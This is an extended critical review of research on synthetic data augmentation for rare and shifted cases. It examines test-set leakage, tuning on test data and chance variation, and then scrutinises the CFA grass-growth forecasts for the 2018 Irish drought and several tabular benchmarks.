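Leakage, in which information from the test set reaches the training process, happens easily when researchers generate synthetic cases before they split the data. Suppose they apply SMOTE to 100 rare records and then put 20 of them in the test set. Each synthetic case blends two records, so about 36% of the synthetic cases (1 − 0.8²) would draw on at least one test record. CFA cases carry the same risk, since each combines values from two records. *Overly Optimistic Prediction Results on Imbalanced Data* (2020) shows that oversampling before the split produces scores that largely reflect memorised cases. Researchers can avoid this by splitting the data first and generating new cases from only the training part in each round of cross-validation.

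Test data can also leak through the definition of an extreme. Suppose a week counts as rare if its temperature is more than two standard deviations above the average. Summer weeks in four training years average 16°C with a standard deviation of 2°C, so the threshold is 20°C. The test summer averages 21°C with the same standard deviation. Pooling all five summers raises the average to 17°C, the standard deviation to 2.8°C and the threshold to about 22.7°C. A training week at 21°C would no longer be rare, and the method would build different synthetic cases. This might help or hurt the score, but a forecaster working before the test summer could not have used the pooled threshold.

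A subtler form is to choose the alteration after looking at the test cases. Kjærnli and colleagues added upward jumps to their training series because they had seen such jumps in the 13 test series. Their result is evidence that altered copies can prepare a model for a known change, but not that anyone could have anticipated it.

Test data can also leak in comparisons with existing models. *RoentMod* (2025) acknowledges that its accuracy figures are probably too high, because most of the models it compares were trained on different splits of the same public X-ray collection, so some test images may have been in their training data.

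*Dataset Identity, Not Novelty* (2026) describes a way to measure how much a detector of unusual inputs gains from training on data from the test source. The researcher fits the detector twice, once with some data from the test source and once with data from other sources only, and scores both versions on the same unseen rows. If the first version beats the baseline by 6 points and the second by 1, then 5 of the 6 points came from training on the test source. The same comparison would work for synthetic cases.

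### Tuning on the shifted test set

Augmentation methods have settings, such as the number of synthetic cases and the tolerance for a match. Trying several settings and reporting only the best test score inflates the result. If ten settings have no real effect and their scores have independent random errors with a standard deviation of 1 point, the best will look about 1.5 points better than it is, on average.

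Tuning on the test set may inflate results only modestly when the test data resemble the training data. Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026), in *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, trained 36,000 models on image and language tasks. In 35 of 40 combinations of model and dataset, the inflation was smaller than the normal variation between runs. Only 2 of the 40 overtook a rival when every model was tuned on the test set, but 18 did when one model at a time had this advantage. Tuning only the new method on the test set is therefore a serious fault even without a shift.

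Under a shift the problem can be much worse, because the best settings for the test data may be very different from those for the training data. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz chose settings in three ways on Colored MNIST, an artificial task in which the link between a digit's colour and its label changes between domains. The table shows the accuracy of plain training and of invariant risk minimisation (IRM), an algorithm designed to find features whose relation to the label is the same in every training domain.

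| Data used to choose the settings | Plain training | IRM |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out records from the training domains | 52.0% | 51.8% |
| Each training domain left out in turn | 34.2% | 36.3% |
| Records from the test domain | 58.5% | 70.2% |

IRM is almost 12 points ahead when settings are chosen with access to the test domain, but slightly behind when they are chosen by ordinary validation. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz concluded that a method is incomplete without a rule for choosing its settings.

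Also in 2020, Teney, Kafle and colleagues, in *On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing*, described how tuning and design had undermined VQA-CP, a benchmark in which models answer questions about pictures and answers that are common in training are rare in the test. Most published methods exploited this reversal, and almost all the researchers tuned on the test set because the benchmark had no validation set. Teney and colleagues called this an example of Goodhart's law, by which a measure stops being a good one once people target it. They wrote a program that ignores the pictures and guesses at random, favouring answers that were rare in training. It got 83% of the yes/no questions right, compared with 43% for a standard trained model. On questions held out from the training data, the program scored 55% and the standard model 79%.

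It is less clear what researchers should tune on instead. Held-out training records usually contain the same spurious links as the rest, so they can favour a model that relies on them, as *Direct-Effect Risk Minimization for Domain Generalization* (2022) argues. One correction gives each held-out record x the weight

w(x) = p_new(x) / p_old(x)

so that records typical of the new conditions count for more. This works in large samples under a pure covariate shift, but someone must know how common each kind of record will be, and no weight can make up for conditions that are missing from the old data.

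Recent evidence gives only weak support for validating on whole left-out domains, even though this seems like a better test of how a model will do in a new domain. Zaveri (2026), in *When Source-Domain Validation Fails to Transfer*, developed a rule on two image benchmarks and froze it before testing it on two others. The rule takes the 16 of 64 configurations that do best on ordinary held-out records, then picks the one with the best combination of high and even accuracy across left-out training domains. Compared with ordinary validation, it changed accuracy in the new domains by 0.1 points on average, with a 95% interval from −0.7 to +1.0. Its choices looked more robust on the training domains in all 14 cases, but only five were more accurate in the new domain.

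No rule for choosing tuning data is reliable, so researchers should pick one in advance and report it. They can also report results from both ordinary tuning and tuning on the test set, as *When Prompts Interact* (2026) does. If a method performs best under both, the choice of tuning data is unlikely to explain its advantage.

### How much of a gain could be chance

Training a neural network involves random choices, such as its starting weights, so researchers should repeat each experiment with different random seeds. If accuracy varies between runs with a standard deviation of 2 points, the difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of 2.8 points, so a 2-point gain could easily be due to chance. With ten runs of each model, the standard deviation of the difference between their averages falls to 0.9 points. In 11 of Zaveri's 14 comparisons, the sign of the effect depended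 on the seed.

More seeds do not make up for a narrow test set. Zaveri notes that five seeds in each of 14 domains are not 70 independent observations. The same applies to repeated records from one farm or patient. If a test set has n records, with m from each farm, and the errors of two records from the same farm have a correlation of ρ, the set is about as informative as

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent records. With 2,000 weeks from 20 farms and a correlation of 0.2, that is only 96, and the margin of error is more than four times what a naive calculation gives. Researchers can allow for this by resampling whole farms instead of weeks. They should also keep each farm or patient on one side of the split if the aim is to predict for new ones. But even this treats the farms as independent, and all 20 went through the same drought. The test may be precise about that drought and still say little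 about the next one.

A few extreme cases can also dominate an average. In Kjærnli and colleagues' study, one of the 13 series accounted for 82% of the original model's total error. Adding the altered copies reduced the median error by 57% but the mean by only 6%, so reporting just one of these figures would be misleading.

### Ordinary conditions

A method can improve predictions in a drought by making the model pessimistic all the time. Suppose augmentation cuts the error in drought weeks from 30 to 24 kg but raises it from 12 to 13 kg in ordinary weeks. The average error falls only if droughts make up more than one week in seven. Even if droughts are rarer than that, a farmer may accept the trade if mistakes in a drought are more expensive, but needs to know the errors for both kinds of week to decide.

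The accuracy figures for ordinary and shifted data must come from the same trained model. Researchers using VQA-CP often checked ordinary performance by retraining on a more balanced dataset, which hid how much accuracy their methods lost on ordinary data. Teney and colleagues' reversed guessing was 15 points worse than plain guessing on yes/no questions held out from the original training data, but only 1 point worse after retraining.

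### A checklist for reading a study

1. Do the synthetic cases join all the real records, or replace some of them?
2. Is there a control of the same size, such as copies of rare records, and did the researchers tune it as carefully as the new method?
3. What would the same money have bought in real data?
4. How do the test records differ from the training records, and is that the change users expect to face?
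5. Did the researchers split the data before generating any cases, and set every threshold from the training part alone?
6. Had they seen the test cases or test scores when they chose the alterations and settings?
7. Is the gain larger than the variation between repeated runs?
8. How many separate farms, patients or events does the test include?
9. How accurate is the same trained model in ordinary conditions?

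## The test on a real disruption: grass growth in the drought of 2018

The Irish grass studies tested synthetic cases on a later year that included a real drought, which is close to how farmers would use the forecasts. Temraz and colleagues published the first study in 2021, and Temraz and Keane applied CFA-SMOTE to the same farm data in 2025. Both studies report lower errors in the disrupted months of 2018. But the size of the improvement depends on the baseline, and the two studies report very different baselines for what appears to be the same training data.

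### The model and its test year

The records come from PastureBase Ireland, an online service where dairy farmers enter how much grass is in each field. Teagasc, the national agricultural research agency, runs it. Kenny, Ruelle and colleagues introduced the model in 2019 in *Predicting Grass Growth for Sustainable Dairy Farming*. They considered an average error of up to 10 kg of dry grass per hectare per day good enough for managing a farm. All the errors below are in this unit. Many existing models built on equations for plant growth had errors of about 10 to 20 kg.

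After cleaning, Temraz and colleagues had 70,091 records from 2013 to 2018. They trained on the 36,529 from 2013 to 2016 and tested on the 14,951 from 2018, with 2017 as a separate test year. They kept the number of neighbours at 30, which had worked best in earlier tests. They classed 3,810 of the training records and 1,736 of the 2018 records as extreme under their two-standard-deviation rule for temperature, rainfall and solar radiation.

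By this measure, 2018 was not exceptional. About 12% of its records were extreme, compared with 9–10% in each of the four years before it and 16% in 2013. The rule uses only one week's weather at a time, so it doesn't account for the dry weeks of 2018 being consecutive.

Temraz and colleagues name March, July and October as the main disrupted months, with a cold spring, a hot summer and a cold autumn. Grass in Ireland mostly starts to grow when the soil is warmer than 5°C. Noone and colleagues report that the soil at one station in the Midlands was below that on 38 of the 73 days from February to mid-April. Growth then recovered and was briefly above normal before the drought reduced it. It did not return to normal until the autumn, so growth in October was not necessarily unusual, even though the weather was.

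### Forecasts without the real extremes

Before adding synthetic extremes, Temraz and colleagues measured how much the real ones improved predictions. Removing all 3,810 from the training set raised the mean absolute error for 2018 from 20.55 to 20.63 kg. The difference is only 0.4%, though it is statistically significant (p < 0.001) because there are so many test records. On a farm with 50 hectares of grass, it amounts to 4 kg a day, about a quarter of what one cow eats at her peak, based on figures in Agriland's *Weather woes see grass growth rates drop 50%* (2018). The error for 2017 rose even less, from 18.58 to 18.62 kg.

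The average over the whole year could understate the effect in extreme weeks, but even if the entire increase came from the 1,736 extreme test records, their average error would have risen by only about 0.7 kg.

Temraz and colleagues also found that the model used extreme training records for 88% of the extreme test records, compared with 12% of a sample of ordinary test records that it had predicted well. They conclude that the model copes with unusual weather by using records of past unusual weather. However, weather is part of the similarity measure, so extreme weeks will tend to match other extreme weeks whether or not this improves the predictions. In the removal test, which measures whether it does, the model did almost as well with only ordinary records.

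The 3,810 real extremes improved the forecasts by just 0.08 kg, so synthetic extremes built from them can do much better only if they add something the real ones lacked, such as dry weeks on more farms.

### Synthetic extremes in place of the full record

The main experiment of 2021 compared three sets of 2,500 cases: real extremes from native counterfactual pairs, CFA cases and DiCE cases. Each set replaced the whole training record, so the model trained on no ordinary weeks. Temraz and colleagues averaged the errors over five random selections of cases. The table shows these averages next to the errors from a later test on the full record.

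| Month of 2018 | Real extremes only | DiCE only | CFA only | Full record | Full record plus CFA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| February | 40.9 | 41.0 | 41.3 | 22.8 | 23.3 |
| March | 40.2 | 35.9 | 31.3 | 16.7 | 17.8 |
| April | 19.0 | 30.4 | 17.6 | 17.1 | 17.1 |
| May | 26.4 | 48.8 | 30.2 | 21.2 | 21.7 |
| June | 24.8 | 30.8 | 21.8 | 23.6 | 23.7 |
| July | 30.0 | 25.6 | 23.4 | 30.3 | 29.9 |
| August | 21.7 | 31.2 | 19.4 | 19.8 | 19.6 |
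| September | 16.7 | 25.0 | 17.2 | 16.5 | 16.6 |
| October | 33.0 | 22.7 | 25.7 | 16.0 | 16.3 |

CFA was the best of the three small sets in five of the nine months. Its error was 22% lower than the real extremes' error in both March and July. DiCE also had a lower error than the real extremes in all three disrupted months and was the best of the three sets in October, but in May its error was almost twice theirs.

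In March, the CFA cases alone gave a much larger error than the full record, 31.3 kg against 16.7 kg. They did better than the full record in July, with an error of 23.4 kg against 30.3 kg, and slightly better in June and August.

The size of the sets may explain part of this pattern. Thirty neighbours are 1.2% of a set of 2,500 but only 0.08% of the full record, so with a small set the model has to include less similar weeks, and its forecasts drift toward the set's average. This drift would have helped in July 2018, when growth was far below normal for the season. It would have hurt in February and March, when the grass was hardly growing, and the forecasts from all three small sets were poor in those months.

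CFA may have beaten the real extremes in July because the two sets had different mixes of seasons. A set with fewer warm, wet summer weeks would have produced lower July forecasts, but Temraz and colleagues do not report how each set was spread over the year. Size cannot explain the result, because both sets had 2,500 cases.

The differences between the three sets were statistically significant in every month. The reported statistics imply 724 test records in March and 1,483 in July, but all the records come from a single year.

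The source of the DiCE cases is also in doubt. Temraz and colleagues write that the cases came from the records of 2013 to 2016, but DiCE originally produced 14,951 cases, exactly the number of test records from 2018. This may be an error in the text, but if DiCE did alter the 2018 records, details of the test year leaked into the DiCE set.

### Synthetic extremes added to the full record

Temraz and colleagues acknowledge that anyone using CFA in practice would presumably add the cases to the full record, and they report a test of this in their closing discussion. The error fell from 30.3 to 29.9 kg in July and by smaller amounts in August and April. It rose in the other six months, most in March, from 16.7 to 17.8 kg. The average error, with each month weighted equally, rose from 20.4 to 20.7 kg.

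The paper concludes that CFA "still delivers improvements, but only in the more extreme months", which it lists as April, July and August. Those are the only months in which the error fell. Earlier, the paper lists the disrupted months as March, July and October, and their average error rose from 21.0 to 21.3 kg. July is the only month on both lists, and its error fell by 0.4 kg, or about 1%.

The Insight Centre, the research centre behind the work, was more confident in its public account, *Insight Climate* (2022), which said that with the artificial data the models "could continue to accurately predict grass growth" in the drought. But an error of 29.9 kg is three times what Kenny and colleagues considered good enough. Teagasc's *Grass10 Weekly Update* (2018) gives the average growth on 10 July as 29 kg, so predicting zero growth on every farm would have been about as accurate that week.

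### The 2025 study

Temraz and Keane call the earlier comparison of small sets "very circumscribed" because it left out the ordinary records. In the new study they kept the ordinary records and added synthetic extremes until the two groups were the same size. They did this for 12 training sets with different *imbalance ratios*, the number of ordinary records for each extreme one. One set contained every record and had a ratio of 8.5. Four had all 3,810 extremes but only 6,000 to 15,000 ordinary records. The other seven had all 32,719 ordinary records but only 200 to 3,000 extremes.

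With 200 real extremes, balancing the training set takes 32,519 synthetic cases, which make up about half of it. The original CFA set of 2021 had only 4,028 cases, so one would expect a stronger effect here, whether helpful or harmful.

The study compared CFA-SMOTE with five other conditions: no added cases, SMOTE, Borderline-SMOTE, Geometric SMOTE and DiCE-SMOTE. Borderline-SMOTE interpolates only from extremes near the boundary with the ordinary records. Geometric SMOTE draws new cases from a region around each extreme instead of from a line between two. DiCE-SMOTE applies SMOTE to DiCE cases. The table shows the errors for March at four of the 12 ratios.

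| Ordinary records | Real extremes | No added cases | SMOTE | Geometric SMOTE | CFA-SMOTE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32,719 | 200 | 38.6 | 35.2 | 29.3 | 24.9 |
| 32,719 | 1,000 | 39.9 | 35.8 | 31.7 | 23.9 |
| 32,719 | 3,810 (full record) | 44.7 | 39.5 | 31.3 | 34.8 |
| 6,000 | 3,810 | 39.7 | 36.6 | 37.6 | 36.8 |

CFA-SMOTE reduced the March error by 13.7 kg at the most extreme ratio, but by only 2.9 kg at the mildest. With 200 real extremes, it also reduced the July error from 25.3 to 20.8 kg and the October error from 23.7 to 16.0 kg.

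SMOTE is a size-matched control. It reduced the March error by 3.4 kg with 200 real extremes, so rebalancing alone does not seem to explain most of CFA-SMOTE's gain. Temraz and Keane did not test plain copies of the real extremes, which would have been a simpler control.

CFA-SMOTE had the lowest error at seven of the 12 ratios in March and eight in October. In July, CFA-SMOTE and Geometric SMOTE each had the lowest error at five. Geometric SMOTE did better than CFA-SMOTE in all three months on the full record, which is the data a forecaster would have had.

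Temraz and Keane used the Wilcoxon signed-rank test to compare the methods, with 12 pairs of errors for each month. The table gives the p-values.

| CFA-SMOTE compared with | March | July | October |
|---|---|---|---|
| No added cases | 0.003 | 0.006 | < 0.001 |
| SMOTE | 0.009 | 0.052 | 0.002 |
| Borderline-SMOTE | 0.009 | 0.012 | < 0.001 |
| Geometric SMOTE | 0.020 | 0.569 | 0.129 |
| DiCE-SMOTE | < 0.001 | < 0.001 | < 0.001 |

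Twelve of the 15 differences are significant at the 5% level. The exceptions are SMOTE in July and Geometric SMOTE in July and October. But the 12 training sets are samples from one pool of records. Eight of them contain the same 32,719 ordinary weeks, and the test records always come from the same farms in 2018. The p-values are therefore evidence that the ranking is fairly stable when the training data are resampled, but not that it would hold in another year.

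Individual results can also be erratic. Geometric SMOTE had a March error of 31.7 kg with 1,000 real extremes, 73.2 kg with 1,800 and 36.3 kg with 3,000. It also had by far its worst July and October results with the training set of 1,800 extremes. Without that set, CFA-SMOTE's average lead over Geometric SMOTE in October shrinks from 4.3 to 1.8 kg. Temraz and Keane give one result for each ratio and do not discuss the jump.

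They also write that augmentation did not affect the normal months, but they give no figures. This would be surprising, because half the records in the training set are extreme, and in 2021 a much smaller addition slightly raised the error in most of those months.

### Two baselines for the same training data

The full record in the 2025 study has 36,529 weeks (32,719 ordinary and 3,810 extreme), the same number as in the 2021 study and from the same years and source. Both studies tested a nearest-neighbour model on 2018, but their errors without synthetic cases differ widely in two of the three months.

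| Training data | March | July | October |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021: full record | 16.7 | 30.3 | 16.0 |
| 2021: 2,500 real extremes only | 40.2 | 30.0 | 33.0 |
| 2025: full record | 44.7 | 31.8 | 33.8 |
| 2025: full record plus CFA-SMOTE | 34.8 | 26.5 | 24.1 |
| 2025: full record plus Geometric SMOTE | 31.3 | 23.0 | 21.8 |

The 2021 baseline error for March, 16.7 kg, is lower than CFA-SMOTE's best result for that month, 23.1 kg. In October, CFA-SMOTE's best result, 15.9 kg, only matches the 2021 baseline. If the 2021 figures are right, the large March gains reported in 2025 only partly make up for an unusually bad 2025 baseline.

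Neither paper explains the difference. Temraz and Keane write that the earlier study did not test overall performance, and they do not mention its monthly errors on the full record. They also do not give the number of neighbours they used or say whether they rescaled the features.

Growth figures from the time make the 2021 baseline more believable. Agriland quotes PastureBase's administrator as saying grass was growing at 7 to 8 kg a day in mid-March 2018, down from 18 to 20 kg a year earlier. Irish Farmers Journal's *Almost 50% less grass produced to date in 2018* (2018) gives an average of 9.2 kg for the year to mid-April, against a five-year average of 16.2 kg. When growth is that close to zero, a forecast cannot be far too low, so nearly all large errors must be overestimates. An average error of 44.7 kg would mean the model predicted about 50 kg a day in March, a late spring or summer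 rate. An error of 16.7 kg would mean a forecast of about 25 kg.

By the same reasoning, a farmer who expected the previous March's 19 kg would have been wrong by about 11 or 12 kg, half of CFA-SMOTE's best error.

It is unclear what went wrong. The 2025 baseline is close to the 2021 result for real extremes alone, so the program may have left out the ordinary records. Or the features may not have been rescaled, in which case grass cover would have dominated the distance calculation and the model would have matched March weeks with summer weeks that had the same amount of grass.

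The 2025 baselines are also hard to reconcile with one another. Removing 810 of the 3,810 extremes, about 2% of all the training records, reduced the error without augmentation from 44.7 to 39.5 kg in March, from 31.8 to 25.0 kg in July and from 33.8 to 23.2 kg in October. Removing so few records should barely affect most forecasts. Temraz and Keane also argue that the model fails because it has too few extremes, in which case removing some should have increased the error. In July, removing those 810 records helped more than adding CFA-SMOTE cases to the full record.

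CFA-SMOTE did better with fewer real extremes. Its March error was 24.9 kg with 200 of them and 34.8 kg with all 3,810. Temraz and Keane present this as a strength under severe imbalance, but it would also mean that a forecaster with the full record should discard most of the real extremes. One possible reason for the higher error with the full set is that some of its records are typing errors.

The two studies' baseline errors are close only for July, at 30.3 and 31.8 kg. Adding CFA-SMOTE cases to the full record cut the July error by 17%, and Geometric SMOTE cut it by 28%. These are the most credible gains in either study, though CFA-SMOTE's is smaller than the unexplained change from removing 810 records. Even the lower of the two resulting errors, 23.0 kg, is more than twice the limit farmers need.

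### Records the test may have lost

Both studies used cleaned data, and the cleaning may have removed some records that showed the drought's effects. Kenny and colleagues cleaned the farmers' entries by comparing them with growth measured at a research farm from 1982 to 2010. In one version, they dropped every record, including test records, whose growth was more than two standard deviations from the research farm's average for that week. Temraz and colleagues used the same general method but do not state their cutoff.

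Kenny and colleagues put normal July growth at about 100 kg. If the standard deviation were 25 kg (an invented figure), a two-standard-deviation filter would drop every July record below 50 kg. The average farm was at 29 kg on 10 July 2018, so the filter would drop a typical record from that day.

The number of cleaned records had grown every year as more farmers joined PastureBase, but it fell from 18,611 in 2017 to 14,951 in 2018. The filter is one possible reason. Farmers may also have measured less, and Teagasc urged them in its July update to keep measuring despite the low growth. July still made up about 10% of the test records, so the filter cannot have removed all the drought records. But if it removed the worst-hit farms, the test was easier than predicting the real summer. The same filter would have deleted any earlier summer weeks with almost no growth, which are the records CFA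 most needs as templates.

The threshold for extreme weather is a smaller problem. Temraz and colleagues calculated the weekly averages and standard deviations from all six years, so the weather of 2018 influenced which older records counted as extreme. They report broadly similar results with averages calculated within each year, so the effect was probably minor.

### Why CFA might help

Temraz and colleagues suggest that CFA does better than DiCE because each native pair works like a rule for turning an ordinary week into an extreme one. Nearest-neighbour forecasts depend on a few similar records, so well-placed cases can improve them. They also say that pairs with two differences gave more accurate forecasts than pairs with three, four or five, though they do not publish that analysis.

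This fits the test of small sets, in which CFA beat DiCE in seven of nine months, but does not explain why the benefit almost disappeared once the ordinary records were added back. Dilution is a likely reason, since a few thousand synthetic cases would supply only some of the 30 neighbours. The larger July gain in 2025, when half the training set was synthetic, is consistent with this.

But the gain could have a simpler explanation. If the model's July forecasts were too high on nearly every farm, adding any cases with low growth would reduce the error, even if those cases contained no information about which farms would suffer most. Subtracting 20 kg from every forecast might have worked just as well. Knowing whether the forecasts were too high or too low on average would help to distinguish the two explanations, but neither study reports this.

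Temraz and colleagues acknowledge some of the limits. They tested CFA on one dataset in this study, expect its benefit to vary with the severity of the weather, and note that Smyth and Keane had already proposed a more general method. Temraz and Keane argue for "cautious optimism" and say considerable work remains.

Both studies also lack a comparison with each farm's most recently recorded growth. Kenny and colleagues included recent growth among their features, but Temraz and colleagues do not list it. In a long drought, recent growth gives information about the dry soil that a single week's weather does not. A farm that grew 10 kg a day last week is unlikely to grow 70 kg a day this week without rain. Farmers already enter the figures needed to calculate recent growth.

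## Benchmarks on tables with rare classes or few records

The grass studies tested CFA on a single problem. In their 2021 paper on class imbalance, Temraz and Keane tested it on standard public tables, where the task is to recognise a rare class such as very old abalones (a kind of shellfish) or unusually bad wines. They made 25 variants of 10 datasets by changing which classes they treated as common and rare. The variants have between 1.9 and 82 common records for each rare one.

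They trained four kinds of classifier on each variant and compared CFA against six SMOTE-type methods and against no augmentation. Their main measure was the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a classifier scores a randomly chosen rare record above a randomly chosen common one. AUC is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking.

CFA had the highest AUC on 21 of the 25 variants with random forests, 19 with nearest neighbours, 16 with a neural network and 10 with logistic regression. With random forests, CFA raised the AUC by 0.084 on average, compared with 0.005 for SMOTE. With logistic regression, it lowered the AUC on nine variants.

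Some of the 25 variants share data, so they are not 25 separate tests. Seven come from the abalone data, and four of those use the same 689 records for the common class. On two abalone variants, each of the four classifiers has the same AUC with CFA as without augmentation, presumably because CFA found no native pairs and added no records.

### Near-perfect scores for the rarest classes

One wine variant has 25 rare records and 1,457 common ones. CFA raised the random forest's AUC on it from 0.806 to 0.999, while the best of the six other methods reached 0.839. With 25 rare records, the standard error of the AUC is about 0.05, so chance is unlikely to explain a gain of 0.19.

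The test procedure may explain it. For the SMOTE-type methods, Temraz and Keane say they split the data first, added cases only to the training part and tested on the rest. For CFA, they say they found the native pairs in the training data, but also that the "augmented dataset was then used for testing". This may be loose wording, or the test data may have included synthetic cases.

If a share s of the rare test cases is synthetic, the overall AUC is

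AUC = (1 − s) × AUC on real rare cases + s × AUC on synthetic ones

Balancing the wine variant takes 1,432 synthetic cases, so s would be 98%. A random forest that classified every synthetic case correctly, but did no better than before on real ones, would score 0.997. The table shows the same calculation for six of the variants.

| Variant | Common records per rare one | No augmentation | Best SMOTE-type rival | CFA, as reported | Calculated, if the test included synthetic cases |
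|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 1.9 | 0.852 | 0.854 | 0.907 | 0.921 |
| Abalone, 9 or 13 rings | 3.4 | 0.812 | 0.822 | 0.912 | 0.945 |
| Yeast, six classes | 9.1 | 0.787 | 0.818 | 0.937 | 0.977 |
| Red wine, grade 4 or 5 | 12.8 | 0.787 | 0.795 | 0.979 | 0.983 |
| Abalone, 13 rings or other | 19.6 | 0.750 | 0.763 | 0.980 | 0.987 |
| White wine, grades 3 and 9 or 5 | 58.3 | 0.806 | 0.839 | 0.999 | 0.997 |

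On all 23 variants where CFA changed the result, the random forest's reported AUC is within 0.04 of the calculated AUC. A method that really worked would also tend to help most with the rarest classes. But on all of these variants with more than ten common records per rare record, the AUC with CFA is at least 0.979, although the AUC without augmentation ranges from 0.750 to 0.992.

The F1 scores suggest the same thing. F1 combines precision (the share of flagged cases that really are rare) with recall (the share of rare cases that the classifier flags). Unlike the AUC, it depends on how common the rare class is in the test data. A classifier that flags 80% of rare cases and 10% of common ones has an F1 of 0.21 when there are 58 common cases for each rare one, and 0.84 when there are equal numbers of each. With logistic regression, CFA had the best F1 on 22 of the 25 variants but the best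 AUC on only 10. The other methods also trained on balanced data, so balanced training alone is unlikely to explain the difference, but testing only CFA on balanced data would explain it.

The synthetic labels can be checked in the poker variants, because the rules of the game determine the correct ones. In one variant, the rare class is the straight flush (five consecutive cards of one suit, including the royal flush) and the common class is the ordinary flush. The ten features are the suits and ranks of the five cards. Replacing one or two of these values almost never turns an ordinary flush into a straight flush, so nearly all the synthetic labels should be wrong. Yet the random forest's AUC rose from 0.771 to 0.989. It is hard to see how a model trained on wrong labels could rank real hands so well, but it could learn to recognise other hands made in the same way.

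In the other poker variant, the common class is the full house. A straight flush has five ranks and one suit, while a full house has two ranks and at least three suits, so the two hands always differ in at least six of the ten features. With a limit of two differences, there can be no native pairs, so CFA should have added no synthetic cases. But the scores changed, and the neural network's AUC fell from 1.000 to 0.922. The program therefore seems to have allowed more differences than the paper describes. If so, some of the synthetic straight flushes may be correct, but the results would be for a different method from the one in the paper.

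None of this proves that the test data included synthetic cases. The datasets are public, so anyone could check by repeating the experiment and testing only on real records. Until someone does, the benchmark is weak evidence for CFA.

### A version for several classes

Nguyen, Nguyen and Le (2025), in *Resolving Multi-Class Imbalance using Counterfactual Data Augmentation*, describe a clearer procedure. They extended CFA to more than two classes, set aside 20% of the original records for testing and augmented the rest. They used yeast, abalone and white-wine data with three classifiers, and measured the average F1 over all classes. In all nine comparisons, CFA was the best method and SMOTE made the score worse. With random forests, CFA raised the score from 0.63 to 0.78 on yeast and from 0.25 to 0.50 on abalone.

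If the test data were as described, leakage through synthetic test cases cannot explain these gains. But Nguyen and colleagues describe the method inconsistently. In one place, they take the copied features from a record of the rare class, and in another from a record of a different class. They also add a synthetic case to the training set only if a classifier accepts it, but they do not say which records they trained that classifier on. If those included the test records, information from the test set could have leaked into the training set.

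They also report only one split and no variation between runs. They give an imbalance range of 1.86 to 82, exactly that of Temraz and Keane's 25 variants, but their own three datasets do not include the diabetes and poker data at the ends of that range. An independent replication would therefore be stronger evidence than the size of the gains.

### Rebalancing and strong classifiers

Even a fair test may show a gain that a better classifier would make unnecessary. If a classifier estimates probabilities accurately, having k copies of each rare record instead of one changes its estimates in a simple way:

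new odds = k × old odds

Suppose there are nine common records for each rare one, and k is 9. A case with a 20% chance of being rare has odds of 0.25. Copying raises the odds to 2.25, a 69% chance, so the classifier now flags the case at the usual 50% cutoff. Lowering the cutoff to 10% without copying would flag the same cases. Copying does not change the ranking, so the AUC stays the same.

Synthetic cases can change the ranking because they are new records, but a strong classifier may gain little from them. Elor and Averbuch-Elor reported in 2022 that balancing the classes helped weak classifiers but not strong ones, such as boosted trees (sequences of small decision trees in which each corrects the errors of the earlier ones). Neither Temraz and Keane nor Nguyen and colleagues tested boosted trees.

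Temraz and Keane's figures for SMOTE, which do not have the testing problem, fit this objection. SMOTE raised the average AUC of nearest neighbours from 0.841 to 0.870, but random forests scored 0.894 without augmentation. Switching to random forests therefore raised the AUC nearly twice as much as adding synthetic cases did. Both grass studies used a nearest-neighbour model, so some of their gains might also disappear with a stronger classifier.

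### Enlarging a small table with DiCE

Some tables have few records but no rare class. Hasan and Talbert (2021), in *Counterfactual Examples for Data Augmentation*, simulated this with 1994 US census data, where the task is to predict from eight features whether a person earns more than $50,000. They trained a neural network and used DiCE to alter the records of 400 people until the network's prediction changed, which gave 1,000 synthetic cases. They then trained three other models on a fifth of the data, with and without these cases. For comparison, they generated synthetic cases with a generative adversarial network (GAN).

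| Data | Decision tree | Random forest | Bagged trees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole dataset | 78.1% | 80.0% | 81.0% |
| One fifth | 72.8% | 75.3% | 75.7% |
| One fifth, plus DiCE cases | 77.2% | 79.7% | 80.2% |
| One fifth, plus DiCE cases from a network trained on a tenth | 76.8% | 79.0% | 80.0% |
| One fifth, plus GAN cases | 59.4% | 64.7% | 67.7% |

Temraz and Keane later described the benefit as "minimal improvements", but the DiCE cases added more than four percentage points and recovered most of the loss from using less data. The third row is misleading, though, because the network that produced its DiCE cases was trained on the whole dataset. The fourth row is closer to the situation of someone who has only a small table.

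In both rows, Hasan and Talbert appear to have added the synthetic cases before splitting the data into training and test sets. A fifth of the census data is about 6,500 to 10,000 people, depending on the version, so synthetic cases would make up roughly 9–13% of the test set. If the decision tree classified all the synthetic cases correctly and did no better on real people, its accuracy would rise from 72.8% to 75–76%. This could explain more than half of the gain, but not all of it.

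They also trained the models on DiCE cases alone and tested them on real people, which avoids this problem. The decision tree scored 77.9%. But the network DiCE used to produce these cases had again been trained on the whole dataset, and the test set had only about 200 people, so the margin of error was about six points.

The models trained on one fifth of the data were also a weak baseline. About three-quarters of the people in the census data earn less than $50,000, so predicting a low income for everyone would have been about as accurate. Any remaining gain may come from the labels. Real incomes vary widely among people with the same eight features, and a decision tree can fit that noise. The network's predictions are smoother, so training on them may stop the tree from overfitting.

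### Residual augmentation on nine datasets

The strongest results on tables come from Mohebbi and colleagues, who tested residual augmentation on nine regression datasets. They held out 20% of the records for testing, repeated each experiment with 15 random seeds, and used a neural network and boosted trees. Augmentation reduced the mean squared error by 22.9% for the neural network and 6.4% for the boosted trees, on average across five sizes of each dataset.

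The last column of the table below compares the better of the two augmented models with the better of the two ordinary ones, because an analyst would choose whichever model predicts best. All figures are for the largest version of each dataset.

| Dataset | Records | Neural network | Boosted trees | Better model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer performance | 8,190 | −10% | −5% | −5% |
| Wind speed | 6,570 | −6% | −1% | −5% |
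| Satellite images | 6,435 | −20% | −5% | −20% |
| Parkinson's symptoms | 5,875 | −47% | +2% | +2% |
| Wine quality | 5,315 | −5% | −1% | −1% |
| Concrete strength | 1,005 | −27% | −12% | −12% |
| House prices | 1,000 | −27% | −7% | −27% |
| Artificial data | 1,000 | −42% | −5% | −19% |
| Energy efficiency of buildings | 765 | −28% | −21% | −28% |

The last column averages about −13%, which corresponds to a typical error about 7% smaller. The choice of model matters. On the Parkinson's data, augmentation almost halved the neural network's squared error, but boosted trees without augmentation still did better.

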